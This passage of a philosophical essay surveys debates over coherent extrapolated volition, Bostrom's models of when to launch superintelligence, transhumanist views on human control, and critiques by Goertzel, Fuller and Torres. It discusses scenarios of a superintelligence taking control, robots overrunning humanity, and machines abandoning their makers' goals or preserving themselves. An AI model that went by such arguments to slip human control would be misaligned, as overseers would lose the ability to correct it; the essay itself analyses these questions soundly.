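
This result depends on Chloe being ashamed of hating Ben. If she were proud of it, and would stay proud however much she learned and thought, her wish would count against the filter. Ana and Ben would probably outweigh her, but if everyone in the village were like Chloe, the children would go on drinking bad water.

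Yudkowsky expected CEV to be temporary. Its first task would be to work out what people wanted in its place, which might be a different superintelligence, a constitution or no AI at all. He guessed that people would prefer a few background rules that anyone could learn, rather like laws of nature, to a machine that managed their lives in detail. Two days after writing that large changes should depend on broad agreement, he changed his mind because he realised this could make the programmers' first version too hard to replace. He left both views in the essay to show that he was still working on the problem.

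The programmers could stop the process at any time before they set the machine going. Yudkowsky thought they had every right to switch it off, but not to steer it towards results they liked. If the first method failed, they could try others, up to about three in all. Choosing one of three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He thought a team that needed more attempts was incompetent. He also considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After that, the programmers would have no special role.

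Yudkowsky was sure that even a very good future would contain something to horrify people today, comparing it to showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. This would make the Last Judge's job difficult, because he would repeat the Greeks' mistake if he vetoed whatever shocked him, but might approve a disaster if he ignored his shock. Yudkowsky thought the problem deserved its own essay, and was not certain that his theory would need a judge.

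### Whether people would agree

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, a response to the Singularity Institute (SIAI), Hibbard (2005) argued that people's wishes would probably not converge. Any prediction about people covers a range of possible futures, each with its own probability, and there may be no single collective wish that fits them all. Hibbard thought this would be true however powerful the machine was.

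Yudkowsky had allowed that humanity might turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense, but he gave reasons to expect some agreement. He argued that many quarrels come from factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which the corrections would remove. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out. When two peoples hate each other, their wishes conflict, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. But hatreds cancel only if they are mutual and about equally strong, so a small group that everyone else despised could not cancel the hostility of billions.

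If the machine found no agreement, it would shut itself down. Hibbard pointed out that this would not stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method. The shutdown would therefore keep people safe only if later projects were also safe. Since Yudkowsky also told his readers not to let politics distract them, Hibbard expected the theory to have no real effect on the future.

Hibbard also objected to computing a "final" volition in advance. He preferred a machine that would recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's into a single value, give heavy weight to future happiness, and keep interacting with people as it learned. His criticism is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky expected the machine to leave open whatever people had not yet decided, and to give way to direct voting once people's decisions matched what they would want on reflection. Until then,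 though, it would act on predictions about people instead of continually responding to them, as Hibbard's machine would.

Yudkowsky's worry about a machine that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces applies to Hibbard's plan. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine could easily tell a human being from a drawing. No doubt it could, but the worry is about the machine's goal. If its makers had accidentally given it a goal that drawings satisfy, being able to tell drawings from people would not make it choose people.

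Some disagreements might survive any amount of knowledge. Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman discuss these in *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis. In one of their examples, a child asks a robot babysitter for a bowl of ice cream. The robot has to consider fat and sugar, whether the child has eaten his dinner, and whether he is so sad that nothing else will cheer him up. More knowledge would settle much of what the robot has to consider.

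In Keiper and Schulman's harder example, a man is about to shoot someone, and an armed robot can stop him only by shooting him first. The gunman may be a police officer, or the intended victim may be a scientist who has gone mad but claims to have a cure for cancer. Keiper and Schulman argue that the robot needs not only to predict what will happen but also to have "certainty and consensus on how one values the different outcomes", which is what moral philosophers argue about. They were criticising Yudkowsky's list of harms that a friendly machine should not cause, but the objection matters for CEV too.

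A defender of CEV could reply that it does not need a consensus at the start, because the machine looks for one among people's corrected wishes and holds back where it finds none. Holding back is fine while Ana and Ben argue about the village's spare money, since nothing terrible happens in the meantime, but the gunman will fire while the machine waits. The rule that a machine should do nothing unless people agree is also a moral position, and people disagree about it.

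### Whether corrected wishes would be better

Boyles and Joaquin (2020) replied to Muehlhauser and Bostrom in *Why friendly AIs won’t be that friendly*. They raised three problems with a machine that reasons about what people would value if they knew more. There are endlessly many conditions to program into it, nobody has specified the ideal values it is supposed to find, and it is unclear how the conditions lead to the values.

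The first problem is least serious if the programmers do not have to list every condition. In Yudkowsky's scheme the machine would only approximate the result of educating people, and would not need to consider every possible course of study. But the order in which people learn things might affect what they end up believing. Yudkowsky thought that if Fred, a hunter-gatherer, learned enough to write a friendly AI, slightly different versions of Fred would probably write different ones. The machine could treat such differences as spread and decide less on Fred's behalf, but the more often it did this, the less CEV would achieve.

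Yudkowsky deliberately left the ideal values unspecified. He thought that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that a machine given only ten commandments would ignore the rest. It might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The drawback is that nobody would have a list of correct answers for checking the machine's conclusions.

The third and deepest problem is that correctly predicting what people would want if they knew more and thought faster does not show that those things are good. For example, a cruel man who learns more may just become better at cruelty. The objection resembles David Hume's point that facts alone do not establish what anyone ought to do, and Boyles and Joaquin cite a paper on that subject.

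Yudkowsky could accept much of this. He wrote that CEV would have no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions if its results contradicted them. He called it his attempt "not to be a jerk", by which he meant not deciding humanity's future himself. The third problem therefore does little to weaken the case for CEV as a fair way to return the decision to humanity. It does more to weaken the case made by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who recommended CEV because they wanted moral progress to continue. They need a reason to think corrected wishes would be better, and not just different.

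### Whether humanity deserves the trust

In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) complained that friendly AI "places too much faith in humanity". He asked whether a machine that followed CEV would explore other stars or spend its resources on luxury homes and sports cars. He also thought that human preferences wildly contradict each other, that the superstitious outnumber the intelligent, and that learning ethics from the world at large would only make a machine worse.

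Yudkowsky had a good answer to the general complaint that humanity is rotten. Anyone who makes it must be comparing humanity with something nicer that a human mind imagined. Özkural wants people to care more about the stars than about sports cars, and the machine would include his wishes too. CEV is meant to extract such ideals from people who do not live up to them. Özkural preferred to look for goals that any civilised agent could accept, whether human, machine or extraterrestrial, such as spreading life and culture. But he found that such goals can seem benevolent and still carry significant risks, so his alternative does not avoid the problem.

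The answer assumes that enough people have such ideals. Yudkowsky admitted that perhaps only 20 per cent do, and the other 80 per cent might vote for rules that suited themselves. They might let anyone with a computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the voters. They might even vote to leave the 20 per cent out of the next version of the process. He called this "a real possibility".

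A reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable with the idea that a majority could overrule what he saw as people's rights. Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. He guessed that people would choose to put a bill of rights into whatever replaced CEV, but he refused to put one into CEV itself.

To explain why, Yudkowsky asked what advice people would give to members of al-Qaeda who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. They would not listen if told to adopt liberal values. They might listen if told to distrust their own present opinions and consult everyone else's improved ones, because they would want an atheist American programmer to do the same. Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow this advice too, and a programmer who writes in his own list of rights does not follow it. This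 is a strong argument against programmers who want to impose their favourite principles, but it shows only that CEV is fair between programmers. A fair procedure can still produce the world that the 80 per cent would vote for, and only the Last Judge could then prevent it.

### Negotiation and reflection as alternatives

In CEV, the machine works out what people would agree to. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, proposed that machines should learn to negotiate with people instead of acting as a judge who reasons alone. He took an example from Michael Sandel's course on justice at Harvard. A doctor has four patients who each need a new organ, and a fifth who is healthy but unconscious. Sandel asked his students whether the doctor should kill the healthy patient to save the others. One student said he would take organs from one of the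 four dying patients and save the other three. Sandel remarked that this was interesting but spoiled the point of the example. Cox thought teachers should encourage exactly this kind of thinking, because good negotiators also look for options that remove a dilemma.

Cox wanted to replace the Golden Rule with what he called the Rainbow Rule, which is to treat others as they want you to treat them. People are often wrong about what others want, so the best way to find out is usually to ask. Cox was arguing against ethical theories that let one person deduce the right answer, but his point also counts against CEV. Ana, Ben and Chloe might have thought of the filter themselves if someone had brought them together to discuss the well, and they would then have understood and accepted the decision.

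Negotiation has its own problems. It involves people as they are, so Chloe would still hate Ben when they negotiated. Cox acknowledged that negotiators may agree on something that harms people who are not present, and that some people cannot negotiate effectively. He also mentioned the Athenians, who demanded the surrender of the small island of Melos on the grounds that the strong take what they can. A superintelligence would be in the Athenians' position, and might also be able to talk people into almost anything. It would negotiate fairly only if it was already friendly, so negotiation cannot make a machine friendly, although it can guide one that already is.

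In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad propose a related approach, a moral parliament, in which rival moral views hold seats as political parties do and no single view dictates every decision. The approach does not require predicting that the rival views would eventually agree.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The AIs would first have to be aligned, coherent and well tested. Like Muehlhauser and Bostrom, this blogger does not want to lock in present values, but would have the AI change its own mind instead of predicting how people would change theirs, as in CEV. That would avoid having to model billions of people, but if the AI's conclusions began to surprise everyone, it would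 be hard to tell moral insight from a fault.

### Who counts

Yudkowsky would have the machine extrapolate the wishes of all living humans, including those who could not take part in a negotiation. He worried particularly about infants. An infant's mind contains no plan to become a human adult, since that expectation comes from its genes and its parents. A machine that followed only the infant's wishes might turn it into a kind of super-infant. Similarly, a person with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might not want to be rescued in the way other people understand rescue. This was one of his reasons for combining everyone's wishes instead of granting each person's separately. Another was that a collective process could later give individuals complete control over their own lives, but individuals with that control could not later redesign the whole system.

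Chimpanzees would have no say at first. The extrapolated human majority would decide whether to include them in the next version. The machine might still consider their interests, because many people care about animals and might care more if they knew more. Under Bostrom's 2003 proposal for sharing the benefits of superintelligence, a chimpanzee could get a share without a vote. But its welfare would then depend on human sympathy, just as the Greek slaves' welfare depended on their owners' sympathy.

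Digital minds are a harder case. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) treats the moral status of machines as an ethical question, as well as the harm they might do. If conscious programs could vote, anyone with enough hardware could multiply his influence by copying himself, but denying them the vote might mean that a conscious upload of a person loses that person's vote.

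The extrapolation might create digital minds, because to predict what someone would think after fifty years, the machine might have to simulate him in so much detail that the simulation became a person. Yudkowsky thought that less detailed predictions might be enough, since a large population can be easier to predict than any one of its members. But he worried that forbidding conscious simulations might bias the results, especially on the question of what counts as a conscious simulation.

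Future people do not yet have minds for the machine to model, and which of them will exist depends partly on what the machine does. Yudkowsky thought that there might be trillions of them or more, but that at least some of the key decisions rightly belonged to the people alive now. He expected present people's concern for their descendants to protect future generations. CEV would also take into account later generations' predictable regrets.

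Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there may be a "cosmic host" of very powerful beings, such as advanced alien civilisations, whose preferences or agreements amount to norms for everyone. If so, he argues, people may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. Caring only about humans and other creatures on Earth, or insisting that human norms must always take priority, might be like selfishness or arrogance in a person.

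The proposal raises Hibbard's question about convergence again, on a larger scale. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes Bostrom's admission that the host's members might be anything from fully unified to in open conflict. If they conflict, there may be no single set of norms for a machine to follow. In an introduction to the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author adds that the idea depends on assumptions about how aliens and superintelligences think and what they want, and that these assumptions need better support. Bostrom's machine would have to predict the wishes of beings nobody has observed, while a machine that followed CEV could at least study the people whose wishes it predicts.

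## Transhumanist arguments for human control, and transhumanists who reject them

Coherent extrapolated volition, negotiation and the cosmic host are rival answers to the question of what goals a superintelligence should have. Their supporters all assume that people should answer the question before they build one. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines will probably become far more intelligent than people.
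2. Their goals will not be good for people unless somebody makes them so.
3. The first superintelligence may settle the future for everyone.
4. It could bring immense benefits or destroy everything that people value.
5. People should therefore settle its goals, or make sure that they can keep command of it, before it exists.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom defended most of this in 2014. They compared human intelligence to a camp low on a mountainside, where evolution happened to stop, far below the heights that physics allows. They also quoted Alan Turing, who thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control. They argued that consciousness makes no difference, because an unconscious machine could still be much better than people at steering the future.

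Such a machine could have bad goals without anyone intending it, because what people value may be harder to specify than a goal such as calculating the digits of pi. It might soon outdo people at research, manufacturing, persuasion and strategy. People would then be as unable to negotiate with it as chimpanzees are to negotiate with humans. A superintelligence without rivals could become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order.

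The argument for building a friendly superintelligence depends on its benefits as well as its dangers. If a superintelligence could only do harm, people should never build one. Supporters of friendly AI believed it could also do so much good that never building it would be a disaster, a belief that rests largely on transhumanist hopes such as curing ageing and settling other star systems. Someone who sees no need for these things could accept all their claims about the danger and still prefer a permanent ban.

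### What delay costs future people

Transhumanists hope for an end to ageing and involuntary death, for mind uploading, and for the settlement of space. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how much is lost if people settle space later than they could.

Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, the energy of one star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. Each century of delay would therefore mean the loss of about 10³⁸ human lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. He repeated the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star, which avoids assuming that software can be a person, and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

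Bostrom thought this argument favoured safety over the fastest possible progress, because a delay loses a small part of the future and a catastrophe loses all of it. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, so it would be worth accepting to cut the risk of never getting there by one percentage point. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, and Bostrom put the acceptable delay at over 10 million years. He concluded that a utilitarian should try above all to minimise existential risk. According to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum, many later writers typically use Bostrom's title to mean the loss if humanity never settles space, rather than the loss from settling it late, which was its original meaning.

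The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but it does assume that the future lives would be worth living and that they don't count for much less because they are distant in time or because there are so many of them. Most importantly, it assumes that it is a loss when a happy person never comes into existence. Many people reject this last assumption. They think an empty galaxy is a pity at most, since nobody is there to miss anything, so they don't count the 10³⁸ lives. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, reads such passages as evidence that the real purpose of controlling AI is to bring about a posthuman future.

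### What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which people have duties mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms the people it kills, not because it prevents more people from being born. If nobody alive in 2003 could hope to benefit from the settlement of space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom thought this loss was comparable to other great tragedies, such as world poverty and disease.

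But he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in their lifetimes below 1 per cent. Some of them might then live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. That would give them a much stronger reason to avoid a catastrophe, but also a strong reason to hurry, because anyone who died of old age in the meantime would miss the chance.

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose that a friendly superintelligence would immediately prevent all these deaths, and that an unfriendly one would kill everyone. A year's delay would then allow 60 million deaths, while each percentage point cut from the risk of catastrophe would save 80 million lives on average. The delay therefore saves lives overall if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75 points. The threshold falls as the initial risk rises, because some of the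 people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the threshold is about 0.6 points.

By this calculation, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 16 months. For a utilitarian who counts all possible future people, the same reduction justifies a delay of more than 10 million years. Despite this difference, both have reason to work on the machine's goals before anyone switches it on.

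In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) developed the case for people alive today in much more detail. Replying partly to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, he pointed out that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die every day. He compared the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette.

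His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumed that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that medicine could use it to keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would lead to a cure for ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

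People can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety work cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion each year. His formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk declines. Here is what the formula gives if the risk starts at 50 per cent:

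| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Bostrom found that the best delay in developing superintelligence was usually less than ten years unless the risk was very high and safety work was slow. The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

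One assumption, a constant death rate of 1/40, exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, over three times the true proportion. Bostrom chose this rate because it gives an average of 40 years of remaining life, but most deaths actually come at the end of those years. With the current rate of 0.75 per cent, and safety work that cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives a launch risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19. The right figure for a long delay would be between the two, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

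Bostrom noted that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and allowing for this reluctance lengthens the best delay. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally shortens it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also expected safety work to go fastest just after a general AI exists but before its makers fully deploy it, since they could then study the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore thought a pause of a few months or years would do the most good at that point, a view he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

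The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström was 58, and worried that AI might kill him before he reached 65. On LessWrong, one reader predicted that people would quote the paper's slogans in favour of speed and ignore its qualifications. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a better view. In the preface to the forum version, he had already warned readers not to fixate on the numbers, and explained that he had left out the interests of future generations to keep the text from getting even longer.

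A more serious problem with the surgery comparison is that a heart patient chooses to risk his own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can be read as the expected proportion of people who die. On that reading, his simplest model would justify a launch that was certain to kill nine-tenths of humanity, provided that the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would consider that comparable to surgery. His later models take more account of people's attitudes to risk and of who is worst off. But they still weigh some people's gains against other people's deaths, so they can't be used to determine whether anyone may impose the risk on people who refuse it.

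Individuals may also be willing to take more risk than is good for humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, presumably because a selfish team that would not launch at a risk of 50 per cent might launch at 20 per cent.

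### Becoming the superintelligence

Some transhumanists, most famously Kurzweil, hope to keep control of superintelligence by becoming superintelligent themselves. In *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) reports that Kurzweil expects technology to become part of people and turn them into superintelligences, rather than set people against machines. If this happens slowly enough, it may feel like becoming a new kind of human rather than being taken over by something alien.

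The advantage of this route is that an enhanced person starts out with human goals. Bostrom listed this among the ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, since one that began as an accurate upload might keep the original person's motives. But he warned that the copying, or later improvements, could easily corrupt them. Even a perfect copy would have the motives of one particular person, and everyone else would have to hope that this person was kind and would stay kind.

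It is also unclear how long a combination of human and machine would remain human. Hugo de Garis, a researcher in AI and physics whom Goertzel discusses, argued that brains use very little of the computing power their matter could provide. A hybrid must therefore either limit its machine part to stay balanced or let it grow until the brain does a trivial fraction of the thinking. This resembles Yampolskiy's worry that the brain would become a bottleneck in a cyborg. Goertzel replied that humans have not made ants obsolete, so superintelligences need not make humans obsolete, and that cyborgs might still help to shape the first superintelligence. The comparison with ants is weak support for the idea that people would stay in charge, since ants survive but have no say in what humans do.

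Present technology is a long way from any of this. Brain–computer interfaces let some people move a robot arm by thought, but they don't make those people more intelligent.

According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world get through the transition to superintelligence safely. The team would need to be much better than present researchers at working out how to build a superintelligence safely, but would not need to match the superintelligence itself. If its members had to grow up from engineered embryos, the world would have to wait at least twenty years, and at present rates more than a billion people would die in that time.

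People could also keep control by building only specialised machines, such as one that can only design drugs. This would be most attractive if specialised machines could provide the long lives that transhumanists want. Bostrom imagined a case in which people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI, and fewer people would die during the wait than die in ten years at current rates. However, he did not expect mortality to fall quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach everyone. Specialised systems might also help people make biological weapons or control swarms of armed drones, and somebody would have to stop every other team in the world from building a general machine.

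### Mind children and younger generations

The roboticist Hans Moravec was less concerned about keeping humans in charge. Muehlhauser and Bostrom write that he expected robotic corporations to eventually overrun humanity and take its resources, but thought people might mind this less if they saw the robots as their "mind children".

Muehlhauser and Bostrom answered that not everyone's idea of a happy family is one in which the children kill and eat their parents. More seriously, they argued that people willing to sacrifice themselves for worthier successors would still have to work hard to make sure the successors were worthier, since the alternative might be a mass of computers that did nothing but work on the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who agrees with Moravec therefore still has a reason to influence the machines' goals, though he would not insist that those goals include human survival.

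Hanson compared the conflict between people and machines to the ordinary conflict between generations. Old and young compete for resources, and the old often try to control the values of the young. The young win in the end because the old die. If people accept this, insisting that human values should rule the solar system forever may seem selfish.

The comparison is a good argument against fixing a machine's values permanently, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom made a similar point with their example of the ancient Greeks. It is a weaker reason to stop worrying. Children share most of their parents' basic desires, such as those for food, company and affection, while a machine might want none of these things. Children can also usually succeed their parents without killing them. The comparison is especially awkward for transhumanists, because the values of the young prevail only if the old keep dying.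 If a superintelligence ended ageing, society would need some other way for values to change, which is part of what Yudkowsky hoped CEV would provide.

### Whether caution is un-transhumanist

Other transhumanists thought the fear of superintelligence betrayed the spirit of their movement. Max More had proposed a "proactionary" principle, which holds that people's freedom to innovate is very valuable and that anyone who proposes a restriction must count the opportunities it would destroy. He contrasted it with the precautionary principle, which he described as requiring society to protect the public from any plausible risk and to relax only if further research gives it good reason.

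Goertzel placed both Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the precautionary side. He imagined a caveman warning his friends that farming might kill everybody, so they should be cautious. Goertzel thought the caveman would probably have been right that farming might end badly, but that humanity would have made no progress if it had listened to such people.

The sociologist Steve Fuller made a similar complaint in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He found Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treated risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. Fuller preferred the attitude of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who thought about how people could make the most of the world after a nuclear war. In Fuller's view, preparing for such disasters can bring benefits even if they never happen. The internet, for example, grew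 partly out of the US Defense Department's wish to keep scientists in contact during an attack.

Fuller's examples all involve disasters that leave many survivors, and he thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. If he is right, people should plan for recovery. But Bostrom was concerned with a superintelligence that kills everyone, which would leave nobody to learn from the experience or use the preparations. The caveman example has the same weakness, because if farming failed in one valley, people elsewhere could go on hunting.

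In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues for caution because a catastrophe would destroy the enormous value of the posthuman future. His caution therefore follows from his transhumanist hopes and does not show that he cared too little about them. More's principle does not clearly count against him either, since it favours measures proportionate to the size and probability of the harm. Goertzel acknowledged that Bostrom could defend extreme measures by pointing to the size of the possible impact.

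Fuller also criticized Bostrom for overlooking cyborgs and drawing too sharp a line between humans and machines. He thought that what makes us human is the character of our minds, which might be better off outside the body of an ape. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to protect only *Homo sapiens*. But it does not make a machine that turns the planet into paperclips any less dangerous, since the machine will not spare human minds that have moved into computers.

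Fuller observed that people tend to adapt their desires to the future they expect. He thought that success in the face of such a risk depends largely on whether people, perhaps in the next generation, have changed their values enough to see the result as an improvement. He admitted that those who did not survive, or who had formed their values earlier, might disagree. Approval is therefore a very weak test, since almost any disaster that left a few contented survivors could pass it.

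### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about more than risk. He endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 but soon began looking for an ideal that would suit minds very different from human ones. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) first considered telling a superintelligence to maximise happiness. He worried that this might produce a universe containing nothing but a single endless orgasm. To avoid this, he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of the patterns in the universe.

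He admitted that this principle of "Joyous Growth" was not friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, because humans are far from maximally happy and a machine that followed it would not be very likely to keep them. He therefore added a third value, choice, and called the result "Voluntary Joyous Growth". It would let people choose to be unhappy or stay as they are.

Adding choice to the principle protects people less than it seems to. Goertzel did not make choice an absolute right, and when two beings' wishes conflict, his principle favours the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth. Suppose some people want to keep their valley as it is, and a superintelligence wants to build a vast new mind there. If the new mind would be happier and more complex than the people, the principle appears to favour the superintelligence.

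By 2015, Goertzel doubted that goals were the right way to think about very advanced minds. He drew on David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", a process in which many interacting parts organise themselves into larger wholes, with no goal fixed in advance. Goertzel compared this to the development of a child, who becomes interested in entirely new things as well as getting better at pursuing existing aims. A machine that protected its original goals for ever could not develop in this way, so he thought it a mistake to look for a guarantee that a superintelligence would keep the goals its makers gave it. He wanted to ask instead how people could take part in the growth of the next kinds of intelligence and still feel that they belonged to what was coming.

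Goertzel also disputed the claim that nearly all advanced machines would try to preserve themselves and their goals. He expected a system that builds the most powerful successor it can to beat a rival that builds only successors sharing its identity and goals, because the first system has more designs to choose from.

This is a good objection to the idea that a superintelligence must have fixed goals, but it is not very reassuring. The systems best at producing powerful successors win such a contest, whether or not they are kind to people. Goertzel agreed that a machine with friendly goals would probably lose them as it rewrote itself. If so, that is a reason to rely less on friendly AI, but not to feel safer without it.

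Goertzel disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky mainly about probability. He accepted that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but complained that Bostrom kept moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. He also thought Bostrom underestimated how much AI could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, and he had proposed an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity for a time. Goertzel is right that nobody knows the probabilities. But he called the chance of extermination "not that high" based on his own intuition, and the argument for control doesn't need a high probability, since the calculation for people alive today justifies waiting a year to remove a 1 per cent risk.

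### Whether greater intelligence brings better morals

Some people hope that human control will be unnecessary because a machine much more intelligent than humans will also be more moral. If so, people may be wrong to insist on their own primitive values. Muehlhauser and Bostrom replied with the orthogonality thesis, which says that a clever plan can serve a good or a bad purpose. They added that intelligence does not bring morality even among humans, since some villains are clever and some decent people are not.

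Bostrom had examined the philosophical objections in 2012. One is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truths and therefore want to act on them. David Hume would have denied this, since he thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom argued that the thesis survives even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be very intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. It might even lack anything corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

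Another objection is that some goals are irrational. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than have a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but pointed out that the man could still be excellent at making predictions and plans. He could, for example, efficiently schedule his most painful dental treatment for Tuesdays. Bostrom calls this kind of skill intelligence, and it would make a superintelligence dangerous even if its goals were irrational.

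Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Goertzel thought these exceptions might matter much more than Bostrom supposed, since some kinds of mind may be well suited to certain goals and hopeless at others. Weinbaum told him that competence and goals develop together and cannot seriously be separated. Goertzel also found it very unlikely that a massively intelligent system would organise itself around a goal as stupid as making paperclips.

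Goertzel's objection depends on what he means by "stupid". A final goal can't be stupid in the sense of being a poor means to something else, because it isn't a means to anything. If Goertzel means only that making paperclips is worthless, Bostrom would agree, but would add that the machine could still pursue that goal.

Goertzel's best objection is that even if a brilliant machine could in principle have a terrible goal, this doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. He remarked that, according to physics, your head could in principle turn itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. People will design real machines, teach them and live with them, so the machines will not be random selections from all possible minds.

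This is correct. The thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but it does not show that one is likely to be bad. To show that, Bostrom also needs his claim that simple goals are easier to build into a machine than humanlike ones. Goertzel hoped instead that a machine would learn complex human values from its dealings with people, though he conceded that it could learn the wrong lessons. If he is right, programmers may not need to write those values down. People would still have to teach them before the machine became too powerful to correct, so Goertzel's alternative is also a way of settling a machine's goals in advance.

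## The charge that control serves a posthuman future

Goertzel, Moravec and Bostrom wrote openly about what might come after humanity. The philosopher Émile Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a similar hope from their readers. Torres used to accept longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, but came to believe it was deeply harmful. In the 2025 Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

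Torres accepts much of what the book says. A superintelligence that nobody could control would probably kill everyone, and companies should stop trying to build one, although Torres doesn't think they are anywhere near succeeding. The complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop for the wrong reason, and only for a while. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares want a future in which posthumans fill the universe.
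2. They think a controllable superintelligence would bring that future about.
3. Their book does not tell its readers so.
4. That future would displace *Homo sapiens*.
5. The "humanity" they want to save is therefore not the one their readers have in mind.

The posthumans are mostly digital. Torres calls them "digital space brains" and describes them living in vast computer simulations, powered by swarms of solar collectors that capture nearly all of the sun's energy. Ordinary people would be of no use to them and would consume resources they could use for grander things. Torres expects that our species would lose its power and then disappear. Traditional eugenicists wanted to improve the human species, whereas this would replace it, so Torres calls the idea "digital eugenics".

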